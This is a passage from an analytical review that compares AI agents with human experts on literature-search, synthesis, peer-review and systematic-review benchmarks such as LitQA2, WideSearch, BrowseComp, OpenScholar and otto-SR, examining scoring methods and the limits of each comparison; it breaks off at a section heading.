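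Newer agents have passed the biologists on both precision and accuracy. In *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 was given LitQA2 questions without the answer options, which makes guessing much harder. It answered 95.6% of them, with a precision of 82.6% and an accuracy of 78.9%. Out of 100 questions, that is about 79 right, 17 wrong and 4 declined. It gave more correct answers than PaperQA2, but also more wrong ones. Its accuracy was 70.3% when it used ordinary web search instead of a specialised index of the life-sciences literature.

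Scores on the multiple-choice version are higher still. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific agents, uses 75 LitQA2 questions whose source papers are all in its own collection in full text. In October 2026 *SAIL* (2026) listed two small open models at 94.67% on this subset, or 71 out of 75. This isn't a fair comparison with the biologists' 67.7%, because they did not have a collection that was certain to contain the answer, and the questions have been public for two years. But the gap is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

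Success at LitQA2 doesn't carry over to the rest of a biologist's work. LitQA2 is part of a larger suite, LAB-Bench, which also covers tasks such as reading figures and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares several open models, all of which scored below human experts on every LAB-Bench test it includes except LitQA2 with search tools. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor with more than 1,900 tasks, describes the original's multiple-choice format as a concession that made grading easier.

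### Articles about genes, and papers that disagree

For its second test, which came closer to synthesis, FutureHouse built WikiCrow, a system that writes an encyclopedia article about a human gene by calling PaperQA2 several times, on topics such as the gene's structure, its function and its role in disease. Each article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. FutureHouse generated 240 articles for genes that already had a reasonably full Wikipedia article, and paid four experts to grade 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which source each came from.

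The experts found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's. An unsupported statement may still be true if the writer cited the wrong paper, so Skarlinski and colleagues went through the errors. They counted 12 in WikiCrow and 26 in Wikipedia where the statement contradicted its source or went beyond it, and 10 in WikiCrow and 16 in Wikipedia where the citation was misplaced.

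This is good evidence that the agent cited its sources more reliably than Wikipedia's editors in 2024. Its articles averaged 1,219 words and Wikipedia's 890, so the agent's advantage didn't come from writing less. However, the experts graded each statement separately, so nobody checked whether an article had left out something important. When two or more experts graded the same statement, their verdicts matched 31 times out of 40.

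Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who add to articles over many years. A specialist paid to spend a week on an article would be harder to beat. Only 3,639 of the 19,255 human genes that code for proteins had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub, so for most genes there was little or no existing article to beat.

The third system, ContraCrow, extracts the claims from a paper and uses PaperQA2 to check whether other papers contradict them. It rates each claim from 0 to 10, and FutureHouse counted a rating of 8 or more as a contradiction. In one case, a 2010 study linked high levels of the protein LEF-1 in bowel cancer to longer survival, and a 2011 study linked them to shorter survival.

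ContraCrow checked 3,180 claims from 93 randomly chosen biology papers and flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts read its reasoning and the passages it cited for a sample of 100 contradictions, and agreed with 70% of them. At that rate, they would agree with about 1.64 per paper. The contradicted claims are not necessarily wrong. For example, a 1985 paper found a certain protein in only one part of the cell, and later work found it elsewhere.

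FutureHouse ran a stricter check, because agreeing with an argument is easier than reaching the same conclusion unaided. It gave five experts 30 claims with the passages ContraCrow had read, but without its reasoning. The experts agreed with each other on 75.5% of the claims and with ContraCrow on 60.4%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow was overconfident.

ContraCrow also missed many contradictions. FutureHouse had turned LitQA2 questions into statements, about half of them true and half false, and ContraCrow classified 73% correctly. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the true statements, so to score 73% overall it must have caught only about 53% of the false ones. It presumably overlooks many real contradictions too.

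ContraCrow's score can't be compared with a human one, because nobody asked experts to check 3,180 claims against the whole literature. The result shows that an agent can attempt a job too large for most teams and that most of what it flags passes a quick check. It doesn't show that the agent judges contradictions better than an expert, and the stricter check suggests the opposite.

### Filling a whole table

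Each LitQA2 question is about a single finding. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks in which an agent must collect many facts and arrange them in a table. The team, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took its questions from real users. One task is to find the minimum grades for a master's in civil engineering at 16 American and Australian universities. Another is to list the date, tour name, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows.

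The tasks are difficult because they require finding every fact without a mistake, though no single fact is hard to find. The average answer contains about 939 facts for the English tasks and about 2,000 for the Chinese ones. People who worked through 100 of the tasks spent an average of 2.33 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages on each.

Wong and colleagues scored the tables in three ways. The success rate is the share of tables with nothing missing, wrong or extra. Row F1 gives credit for each fully correct row, and item F1 for each correct cell. The table below compares two of the best systems of 2025 with one person working alone, and adds two newer results from the *WideSearch* leaderboard run by OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models.

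| | Perfect tables | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents (2025) | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, several agents (2025) | 3.6% | 38.5% | 62.2% |
| One person (2025) | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 21.0% | not given | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 22.0% | not given | 83.4% |

In 2025, a person working alone was well ahead of every AI system on every measure. In the later version of *WideSearch*, for the 2026 ICLR conference, the best success rate rose only to 7%. Agents left out correct entries more often than they included wrong ones, so their main weakness was recall, which a broad search is supposed to provide.

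By August 2026 the best models had matched the person working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.3 minutes per question and cost 83 cents. OpenRouter let it read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages, so a full research agent would probably have done better. But the questions had been public for a year, and a model may have learned some answers in training.

The human success rate of 20% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from ten people who each did two tasks and together produced four perfect tables out of 20. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 42%. The ten people had no time limit and could use any tool, including the AI assistants of 2025, so they are a reasonably strong comparison group.

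Wong and colleagues report that several people who check each other's work can get nearly 100% of the tables right. This is close to true by definition, because the answer key itself came from several people searching and cross-checking. Still, it shows that a careful team can finish the job. An agent in 2026 matches one person on this test, but no AI system comes near a team's result.

### Why one missing row changes the picture

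Item F1 and the success rate can give opposite impressions of the same table. OpenRouter gives the example of a request for the abortion clinics open within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, in 2024. The correct table has six rows of five cells. The model found three clinics and got one clinic's Saturday hours wrong, so 14 of its 15 cells were correct.

The table's precision was 14 out of 15, or 93%, and its recall was 14 out of 30, or 47%, which gives an item F1 of 62.2%. It should have had six rows but had three, two of them fully correct, so its row F1 was 44%. Its success rate was zero. A table with all six clinics and the same wrong opening hours would have had an item F1 of 96.7% and would also have counted as a failure.

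The larger the table, the harsher the success rate becomes. Suppose that each cell has the same chance $p$ of being correct, regardless of the others. The chance of a perfect table with $n$ cells is then

$$P(\text{perfect}) = p^{n}$$

A system or person who gets each cell right 99% of the time would complete a 100-cell table without errors 37% of the time, but a 939-cell table less than once in 10,000 attempts. To get 20% of 939-cell tables entirely right, they would need to be correct on 99.8% of cells.

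Errors tend to cluster. An agent that overlooks one tour misses every concert on it, while in another task it may miss nothing. This is how GPT-5.6 Sol could average only 84% by item and still complete a fifth of the tables.

Running an agent many times improves its item F1 much more than its chance of producing a perfect table. Wong and colleagues had the Kimi K2 model attempt each task 128 times and kept the best result. The item F1 approached 80%, but the share of tasks with even one perfect table stayed below 20%. Both figures overstate how well the agent would do in practice, because a user without the answer key couldn't tell which of the 128 tables was best.

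*Ko-WideSearch*, a 2026 test of twenty web agents, shows the same gap in Korean. Agents usually found the right set of entries but failed to complete the rows. In one example, the item F1 was 92.8% and the row F1 was 53.7%. Searching more or spending more did not close the gap. Agents had the most trouble with free-text cells and usually got names and dates right.

All-or-nothing scoring gives people low scores too. *CAP* (2026) gave people and web-browsing agents tasks that spanned 2 to 14 websites, and counted a task as a success only if the result met every requirement. People succeeded at 10% and the best agent at 8%. The testers found that people who failed could do every step but typically forgot one requirement in a long list, so they consider partial completion, on which people scored 35%, more informative. An agent's low success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human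 rate for comparison.

The better score depends on the use. Someone planning a mailing to concert venues can tolerate a few errors, so item F1 is more useful. A systematic review needs nearly every trial, so an item F1 of 84% would not be good enough without a thorough check. Neither score distinguishes important cells from unimportant ones.

### Facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests depth more than breadth. Each question has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. It is the search test with the widest gap between AI and people.

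OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports BrowseComp scores of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists 93.3% for a group of Claude Mythos 5 agents working together and 88.0% for a single agent. People do far worse, and OpenAI's paper introducing BrowseComp reported that they solved 29.2% of the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) trained professional annotators on BrowseComp questions, required them to spend at least two hours on each question before giving up, and accepted anyone who solved two out of ten.

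By published scores, AI passed people on these questions long ago, and by a factor of three. But *LiveBrowseComp* found that much of this success doesn't come from searching. With all search tools switched off, the six models it tested answered between 20% and 45% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four tries.

A second experiment left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. Average scores fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2%. Scores should have stayed about the same if the agents had fallen back on a good guess when they found nothing useful, but they abandoned correct guesses to follow misleading documents. More than half of their queries started from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had read.

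Guessing an answer and then checking it is a legitimate way to search, and knowledgeable people often do it, but it works badly when the answer is new. To test this, *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, such as minor sports results and earthquake records. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than they did on BrowseComp. People needed about as much effort for the new questions as for the old ones, so the drop isn't a sign that the new questions are inherently harder.

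A model that scores 75% on BrowseComp would thus drop to between 35% and 50%. That is still above the 29.2% people scored on the original questions, but by much less than a factor of three. The study dates from May 2026, and newer models may well lose less. The fresh questions are the better guide to synthesis, since people usually commission a review to learn something that isn't already well known.

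Low human scores on such tests can also be partly due to how the questions were chosen. *LiveBrowseComp* gave every draft question to three people and discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. This guarantees that people find the test hard, but not that AI does. LitQA2 had the opposite bias, because its writers tried drafts on ChatGPT and revised those it answered easily.

### What a short answer can't show

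Questions with checkable answers can be scored with little reliance on opinion, but to write them, testers have to remove much of what makes synthesis difficult. LitQA2 targets findings that appear in only one paper, so an agent seldom has to decide between two papers that disagree. WideSearch accepts only facts that stay the same over time and don't depend on point of view.

Tests like this don't measure judgment about which results to combine, as the zinc review shows. Anyone could turn its 34 trials into a WideSearch task, with a row for each trial and columns for the dose, the number of participants and the length of their colds. A good agent might fill in most of the table within minutes, saving the reviewers weeks of work. But even a complete table could not settle the dispute between Cochrane's reviewers and their critics over averaging nasal sprays with lozenges, because both sides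 already had nearly all of these facts.

WideSearch also supplies the column headings, whereas a reviewer has to work out which columns the table needs. A reviewer who left out a column for the form of zinc would have missed the critics' main point. Wong and colleagues had planned to include commercial deep research products, the agents best suited to this kind of judgement, but dropped them because they kept returning long reports with several tables instead of the single table that the scoring program could read.

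## Blind comparisons in which experts choose the better text

Nobody can mark a long answer to an open research question simply right or wrong, so testers often ask experts which of two answers they prefer. In a blind comparison, an expert reads a question and two unlabelled answers, one by an AI system and one by a person, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. Choices between two texts are often more consistent than separate marks for each, according to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of research on AI reviewers.

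The main result is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the experts prefer the AI text. If there are no ties, a win rate of 50% means the experts chose the AI and human texts equally often. It doesn't mean that the texts were equally accurate or that the choices were close. A system that wrote far better than people on half the questions and far worse on the other half would also score 50%. Ties make the win rate harder to interpret. A system that wins 45% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 35% is ahead, even though its win rate is below half.

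### OpenScholar against an hour of expert work

The best-known comparison of this kind tested OpenScholar, a literature-synthesis system from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Asai, He and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *OpenScholar*, and *Nature* published the final paper in February 2026.

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words. For each question, one model fetches the 100 passages closest in meaning, and the system adds papers from the web and from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. A second model reads each passage alongside the question and scores its relevance. The ten highest-scoring passages go to a language model, which drafts an answer with citations.

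The language model then writes up to three sentences of criticism of its own draft, for example that the answer covers only one type of experiment. It deals with the criticisms one at a time. If something is missing, it writes a new query, fetches more passages and revises the draft. Finally, it checks that every claim that needs a source has one. When GPT-4o did the writing, removing this self-feedback loop cut the F1 score for citations from 39.5 to 31.0. Revision could also make a draft worse. When the team used the loop to produce training data, a model that compared the versions preferred the first draft about 20% of the time.

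The team also built ScholarQABench, a test with 2,967 questions from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. On the computer science questions, OpenScholar with a small model of eight billion parameters (8B) scored 51.1 for correctness, compared with 45.0 for GPT-4o alone and 45.6 for PaperQA2.

For the blind comparison, Asai and colleagues used 108 questions written and answered by twelve PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, each in their own field and with at least three years of research experience. The writers could search with tools such as Google and Semantic Scholar but couldn't use language models, and they took an average of 56 minutes per question. Sixteen experts, including the twelve writers, then judged the answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions.

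| | Judges preferred AI | Tie | Judges preferred human | AI's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with the 8B model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

The judges preferred the small model's answer 51% of the time and the human answer only 37% of the time, so the small model's lead was larger than the 51% suggests on its own, as in the University of Washington's announcement. If each of the 108 questions counts once, however, the small model won about 55 and lost about 40, and a lead of that size could be due to chance. The GPT-4o version's lead is much too large to be due to chance.

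GPT-4o did far better inside OpenScholar than on its own, which shows how much OpenScholar's search helped. Without it, the model answered from memory, and most of the papers it cited did not exist.

The human side of this comparison was one early-career researcher working for about an hour, which leaves little time to search, read and write. So the study shows that a system costing about five cents a question could beat a quick answer from a specialist. It did not compare the system with a team working for a year, and Asai and colleagues do not claim that such systems can fully automate literature synthesis.

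The recent *Nature* paper tested older models. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the small model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from the same year. Ai2 has since built DR Tulu, which searches in several steps and writes longer reports (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026).

### Length, coverage and five minutes of reading

OpenScholar's answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones when it used GPT-4o and twice as long when it used the small model. Judges may mistake length for quality, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten its answers to 50 of the questions. The short versions averaged 333 words, close to the human length, and judges preferred them to the human answers or called a tie on 75% of the questions, compared with 77% for the full-length answers. Length alone therefore explains little of the result, although 50 questions is a small sample and a shortened answer may contain more facts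 per sentence than ordinary prose.

Coverage mattered more to the judges than organisation. On a five-point scale, they scored the GPT-4o version 0.9 points above the human answers for coverage and 0.8 above for organisation. They found the small model's answers less well organised and less relevant than the human ones, but still preferred them more often than not, apparently because they covered more. GPT-4o alone wrote better organised answers than the humans but covered less, and the judges preferred the human answers. Of the 59 written explanations the team analysed, 29% gave coverage as a key reason and only 9% mentioned the citations. Some judges complained that the system cited outdated or less representative papers.

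The judges spent about five minutes on each comparison. A human answer and a full-length one from OpenScholar with GPT-4o total more than 1,000 words, so reading them would take most of that time, and the judges can't have opened many of the cited papers. When they preferred broader answers, they were choosing answers that appeared to cover more relevant work, and they had to take most of the details on trust.

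### Full literature reviews

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran blind comparisons of whole literature reviews, which require more synthesis than answers of a few hundred words. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several deep research agents, on topics from highly cited surveys of AI research. The judges were 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers. Each judge received topics from familiar fields, could look up the citations, and chose the better draft on four criteria and overall.

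AI systems won only 208 of the 904 decided matches against human drafts, or 23.0%. This figure pools several systems, but Zhao and colleagues also gave each one an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. On the usual Elo scale, the expected win rate depends on the difference between two ratings $R$:

$$P(\text{AI wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{human}} - R_{\text{AI}})/400}}$$

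The table applies this formula to GPT-5.2, the AI system with the highest overall rating in the main comparison.

| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | Expected win rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 1,787 | 1,633 | 29% |
| Citations that support the claims | 1,566 | 1,537 | 46% |
| Structure | 1,503 | 1,322 | 26% |
| Suggestions for research | 1,522 | 1,273 | 19% |
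| Overall usefulness | 1,669 | 1,449 | 22% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human drafts only on citations. It was furthest behind on research suggestions and structure, and Zhao and colleagues remark that AI drafts often resembled efficient bibliographies more than syntheses. A good structure in a literature review is a kind of argument about which pieces of work belong together and why.

The human lead in coverage is more surprising, since breadth is supposed to be AI's strong point. GPT-5.2 used an average of only 38,000 tokens per review, about the length of three or four research papers, so it probably read few papers in full. Part of the gap comes from how people set up the models, since a system built for the job did better. On a subset of the topics, Open Deep Research, from the software company LangChain, was only 80 points behind the human drafts overall, which implies a win rate of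 39%, and it almost matched them on structure.

AI won 70% of comparisons in 2024 and 23% with better models in 2026, but the human texts it was compared with were very different. Zhao and colleagues describe the human drafts only as expert-written. Every topic came from a successful published survey, and if the human drafts were those surveys, the AI systems were competing with work that probably took months, on topics that the human texts had defined. Because a win rate depends on the texts AI is compared with, these two results can't show whether AI has become better or worse at synthesis.

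Nearly all the topics were about AI. A small pilot in biology ranked humans, agents and plain language models in the same order, with larger gaps between them. No model tested in either part of the study is among the leaders of December 2026.

### Criticising a single paper

The closest comparisons between people and newer models come from peer review, in which experts criticise a manuscript before a journal publishes it. Peer review differs from synthesis because the reviewer looks for faults in one paper that someone else has chosen. The reviewer does not have to run a large search or screen studies, and has less need to reconcile studies that disagree. The nearest equivalent in a systematic review is assessing a single trial for bias, and a model could be excellent at that but still miss half the relevant trials.

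Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each paper had up to three official human reviews, plus one each by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read the supplementary files, run code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The scientists judged whether each of 2,960 individual criticisms was correct, how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

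| | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

To pass the second test, a criticism had to have the highest level of significance. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. The other two models also scored lower than the best human on correctness and higher on significance.

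The scientists also compared whole reviews, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in 48.6% of their assessments. The other models did so in 30% and 32%. These figures include ties, so they slightly overstate how often the AI won. But the top-rated human was the best of about three people. If four equally good reviewers assess a paper, each has a one-in-four chance of being the best, so GPT-5.2 was clearly better than a typical reviewer of these papers.

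Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers wrote an average of 8.8. This limit probably helped the models, because a reviewer allowed only five points will leave out the trivial ones, which raises the share that are significant. Kim and colleagues instead call it a stricter bar for AI. GPT-5.2 had higher precision, but it made 259 criticisms that passed all three tests, while the top-rated humans made 544. An author would therefore have received about twice as many good criticisms from the best human reviewer.

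The comparison probably wasn't blind in practice either. The models supported each criticism with quotations and comments in a fixed format that human reviewers don't use, so a scientist could easily have guessed which reviews came from AI.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised problems that no human reviewer had mentioned, and 82% of these were correct, so a human panel benefits from adding an AI reviewer. Replacing the whole panel is riskier, because two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairings, compared with 3% for two humans. Three AI reviewers together also found only 46% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised.

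*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar view among authors and reviewers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, though the AI reviews were labelled as such. They preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, but 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed.

### Paid reviewers against Claude Opus 4.8

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report a much more one-sided result with a newer model. Both work at a Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays experts to review academics' drafts before they go to a journal. They took all 134 human reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the reviews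 they received as high or very high.

GPT-5.5, acting as the judge, ranked the AI review above the human one in every pair where it chose a winner. Three former editors of leading journals also ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor ranked all ten. Ten pairs are enough to suggest a clear preference but too few to measure it precisely. The two had little reason to favour the AI, because the result threatens their own service and, as King told the magazine, they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing.

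The AI judge's verdict deserves less weight than the editors' because AI models can prefer text by other AI models. King and Worthington tried to guard against this by using a judge from a different company, but that may not be enough. When Zhao and colleagues tried Alibaba's Qwen3 as a judge of their literature reviews, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490 and the human drafts 310, although the experts had ranked the human drafts first. King and Worthington also tested for a bias towards style by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, which is a more direct check.

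The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges compared the reviews without seeing the papers, so they may have rewarded form over scholarship. This is a fair criticism of the AI judge's overall ranking, which it based on the two reviews alone. Musgrave also says nobody tested whether form or substance decided the outcome, but the rewritten reviews were a test of that. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that an AI generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. Erz still thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers, and uses them on drafts before showing them to colleagues.

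King and Worthington found no invented sources in the AI reviews, and the rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews. Kim and colleagues, however, found that AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewers. The newer model and the method of checking may each explain part of the difference. King and Worthington compared each review's claims with the manuscript, while Kim and colleagues relied on scientists from the same subfield. Checking against the manuscript exposes a misreading of the paper but is less likely to expose a mistaken belief about the field.

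King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, with mixed results. In the first, which covered 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Errors that readers don't notice

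Experts' preferences are good evidence about qualities they can see on the page. In five minutes, an expert can judge whether an answer is clear and whether it would be a useful start to a project. The expert can also notice when a familiar topic is missing. But without opening the sources, nobody can tell whether a cited trial exists or the answer reports the trial's dose correctly.

Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, showed that judgements of AI-written reviews depend on who reads them. In February and March 2025 they asked four AI tools for a review article on oculomics, the study of signs in the eye that reveal diseases elsewhere in the body. OpenAI's Deep Research wrote the best one, and the team gave Deep Research's reviews to experts and non-experts. The non-experts found them clear and struggled to tell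 them from a human-written article.

The experts were also impressed at first, and one thought a mid-tier journal would probably accept the text. But they found references to articles that didn't exist, some credited to real researchers. The text also described prospective trials that nobody had run and falsely claimed that regulators had approved no AI devices for oculomics. The non-experts had noticed nothing wrong with these statements. Some sections made claims without citations, especially towards the end of longer articles.

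The experts also wanted critical appraisal of the studies and new ideas about where research should go, but one found that the AI was "essentially just paraphrasing previous articles". In several places it relied on older reviews instead of the original studies. Another tool, Manus, claimed to cite nearly 300 papers, but many were missing from its reference list, and most of its text briefly summarised one study after another. Still, one expert said that most human-written narrative reviews were not as good as the one by Deep Research.

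This study covered a single topic and used tools that are now nearly two years old, and its readers did not choose between an AI review and a human one. Current models probably invent far fewer references, as King and Worthington's result suggests. The difference between the two groups of readers still matters, because a vote by the non-experts would not have reflected the false statements.

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scientists spent an average of more than four hours on each assessment of a paper's reviews. When two of them judged the same criticism, they still disagreed about 14% of the time on whether it was correct. Testers can measure error detection more directly by planting known mistakes in a paper and counting how many a reviewer finds.

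The result can also depend on which experts vote. Cochrane's reviewers and their critics Hemilä and Chalker would presumably choose different reports on zinc, even if both reports described every trial correctly.

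## Redoing systematic reviews step by step

A reader who spends five minutes on a report can't see which trials it leaves out. Systematic reviews are easier to check because reviewers document their search terms, the records they found, the studies they rejected and why, and the numbers they copied from each study. The usual reporting guideline is PRISMA, a 27-item checklist with a diagram showing the number of records at each stage. A tester can give an AI system the same records and compare its decisions with people's one by one. If the final answer is wrong, the tester can find out whether the system overlooked a trial or misread a table.

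There is also a lot of time to save. *PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 195 reviews that took an average of 67.3 weeks from registration to publication. It also cites an experienced team that finished a review in two weeks with the automation tools of 2020, so people can work much faster than the year or so they usually take.

However, a published review is an imperfect answer key. Ford, Guyatt, Talley and Moayyedi repeated eight reviews of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome. They found that six had missed a total of 22 eligible trials and wrongly included 35 others, and that the eight together had 80 errors in their extracted data. An AI system that finds trials a published review missed has done something useful, but a second human team can do that too.

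### otto-SR against pairs of researchers

In June 2025 Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues posted *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which they have since revised, on medRxiv, a site for medical papers not yet published in a journal. Their system, otto-SR, automates some stages of a review. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the user uploads the records that a search has returned. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the papers into structured text, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and then full texts, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high extracts the data. All three models are now well behind the most capable ones.

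The team tested otto-SR against graduate-level researchers who worked in pairs, as reviewers normally do.

| Task | Material | otto-SR | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

Out of 100 relevant studies, otto-SR would keep about 97 and the researchers about 82. The researchers were slightly better at excluding irrelevant records, but the 0.2-point difference amounts to at most 65 extra records out of 32,357. When extracting data, otto-SR made about a third as many errors as the researchers, 69 per thousand data points compared with 203.

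For screening, the correct answer was the original reviewers' decision after reading the full texts. The 81.7% therefore measures how well one group of people agreed with another group who had spent months on the topic. otto-SR was scored against the same answer key, so the comparison is even-handed, but keeping a study that the original reviewers had wrongly rejected would count as an error for either side. For extraction, the team built a corrected answer key by having blinded adjudicators check the original reviews' data. This is a better standard, given how many errors Ford's team found in published reviews.

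The revised paper adds a test of how well otto-SR assesses risk of bias, using 345 studies from 12 reviews. On a scale where 1 is perfect, otto-SR's agreement with the adjudicated judgements was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 with a tool for non-randomised studies and 0.74 with one for studies of diagnostic tests. The researchers did not take this test, so the results can't show that otto-SR does this better than people.

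The human baseline is the weakest part of the claim that otto-SR is superhuman. Elicit, which sells a competing product, puts pairs of human reviewers at 98% sensitivity and 69% specificity on abstracts. A pair that sensitive would have narrowly beaten otto-SR at finding relevant studies, but it would also have kept 310 of every 1,000 irrelevant records, while the researchers in Cao's test kept 19. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers who see only an abstract tend to keep anything doubtful and decide later. Still, human reviewers can be cautious or strict, and the size of otto-SR's lead depends heavily on which kind it is compared with.

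### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

The team then had otto-SR repeat and update all 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's journal, starting from 146,276 records. This took two days, and the team estimated that people would have needed about 12 work-years. The original reviews included 64 eligible studies, and the new versions included 114.

Some of the 50 extra studies may be newer than the reviews, since the team updated the reviews as well as repeating them. In the first version of the paper, they counted a median of two studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. otto-SR also wrongly excluded some studies, with a median of zero per review and an upper quartile of 0.25. If the quartile was calculated in the usual way, nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one.

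According to the revised paper, two people reviewed every discrepancy before the team calculated the pooled results. The count of 114 is therefore a joint result of otto-SR and human reviewers, while the screening and extraction figures in the table are for otto-SR alone. Checking discrepancies also can't reveal a study that both otto-SR and the original authors missed.

With the new data, results in two reviews became statistically significant and a result in one review stopped being significant. Such changes are expected when a review gains many studies. If a review goes from five trials to nine of the same size, and their results differ only by chance, its confidence interval becomes about a quarter narrower. An interval that just included zero may then exclude it. A doctor's decision might not change as a result, and a review's written conclusion depends on more than significance. A test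 called SciConBench examines written conclusions separately.

The figure of 12 work-years also overstates how much work otto-SR did. It works out to about a year per review, but people spend that year on the whole job, from writing the protocol to answering a journal's referees. otto-SR started from existing questions and did only some of the stages.

### From "superhuman" to "high performance"

The otto-SR team softened its claims when it revised the paper. The first abstract, reproduced on the otto-SR page, described a workflow that ran "from initial search to analysis" and concluded that language models can "autonomously conduct and update systematic reviews with superhuman performance". The revised abstract describes otto-SR as automating three of the most labour-intensive tasks and concludes that models have "high performance" in them. It omits "autonomously", "superhuman", the two days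 and the 12 work-years, although the main scores are identical. Cao's abstract for a May 2026 conference, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, still uses "superhuman" but not "autonomously".

Sceptics had objected within days of the first version. *Nature* interviewed Justin Clark of Bond University, and *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025) reprinted part of the report. Clark became less excited after seeing that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". It did not design the review, search for studies, assess their risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. Clark expected software to be able to add new studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but thought the ability to produce a review from scratch would take longer to develop.

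The new risk-of-bias test addresses one item on Clark's list, and the narrower wording amounts to conceding much of the rest. In autumn 2026 Cruz and colleagues still listed the work as a preprint. Outsiders have had little chance to test the system because its developers had not released it as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians. The problem extends well beyond otto-SR. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* is a survey of such studies by Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, and its full title adds that they rarely came with verifiable safeguards.

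### Six chatbots and one cancer review

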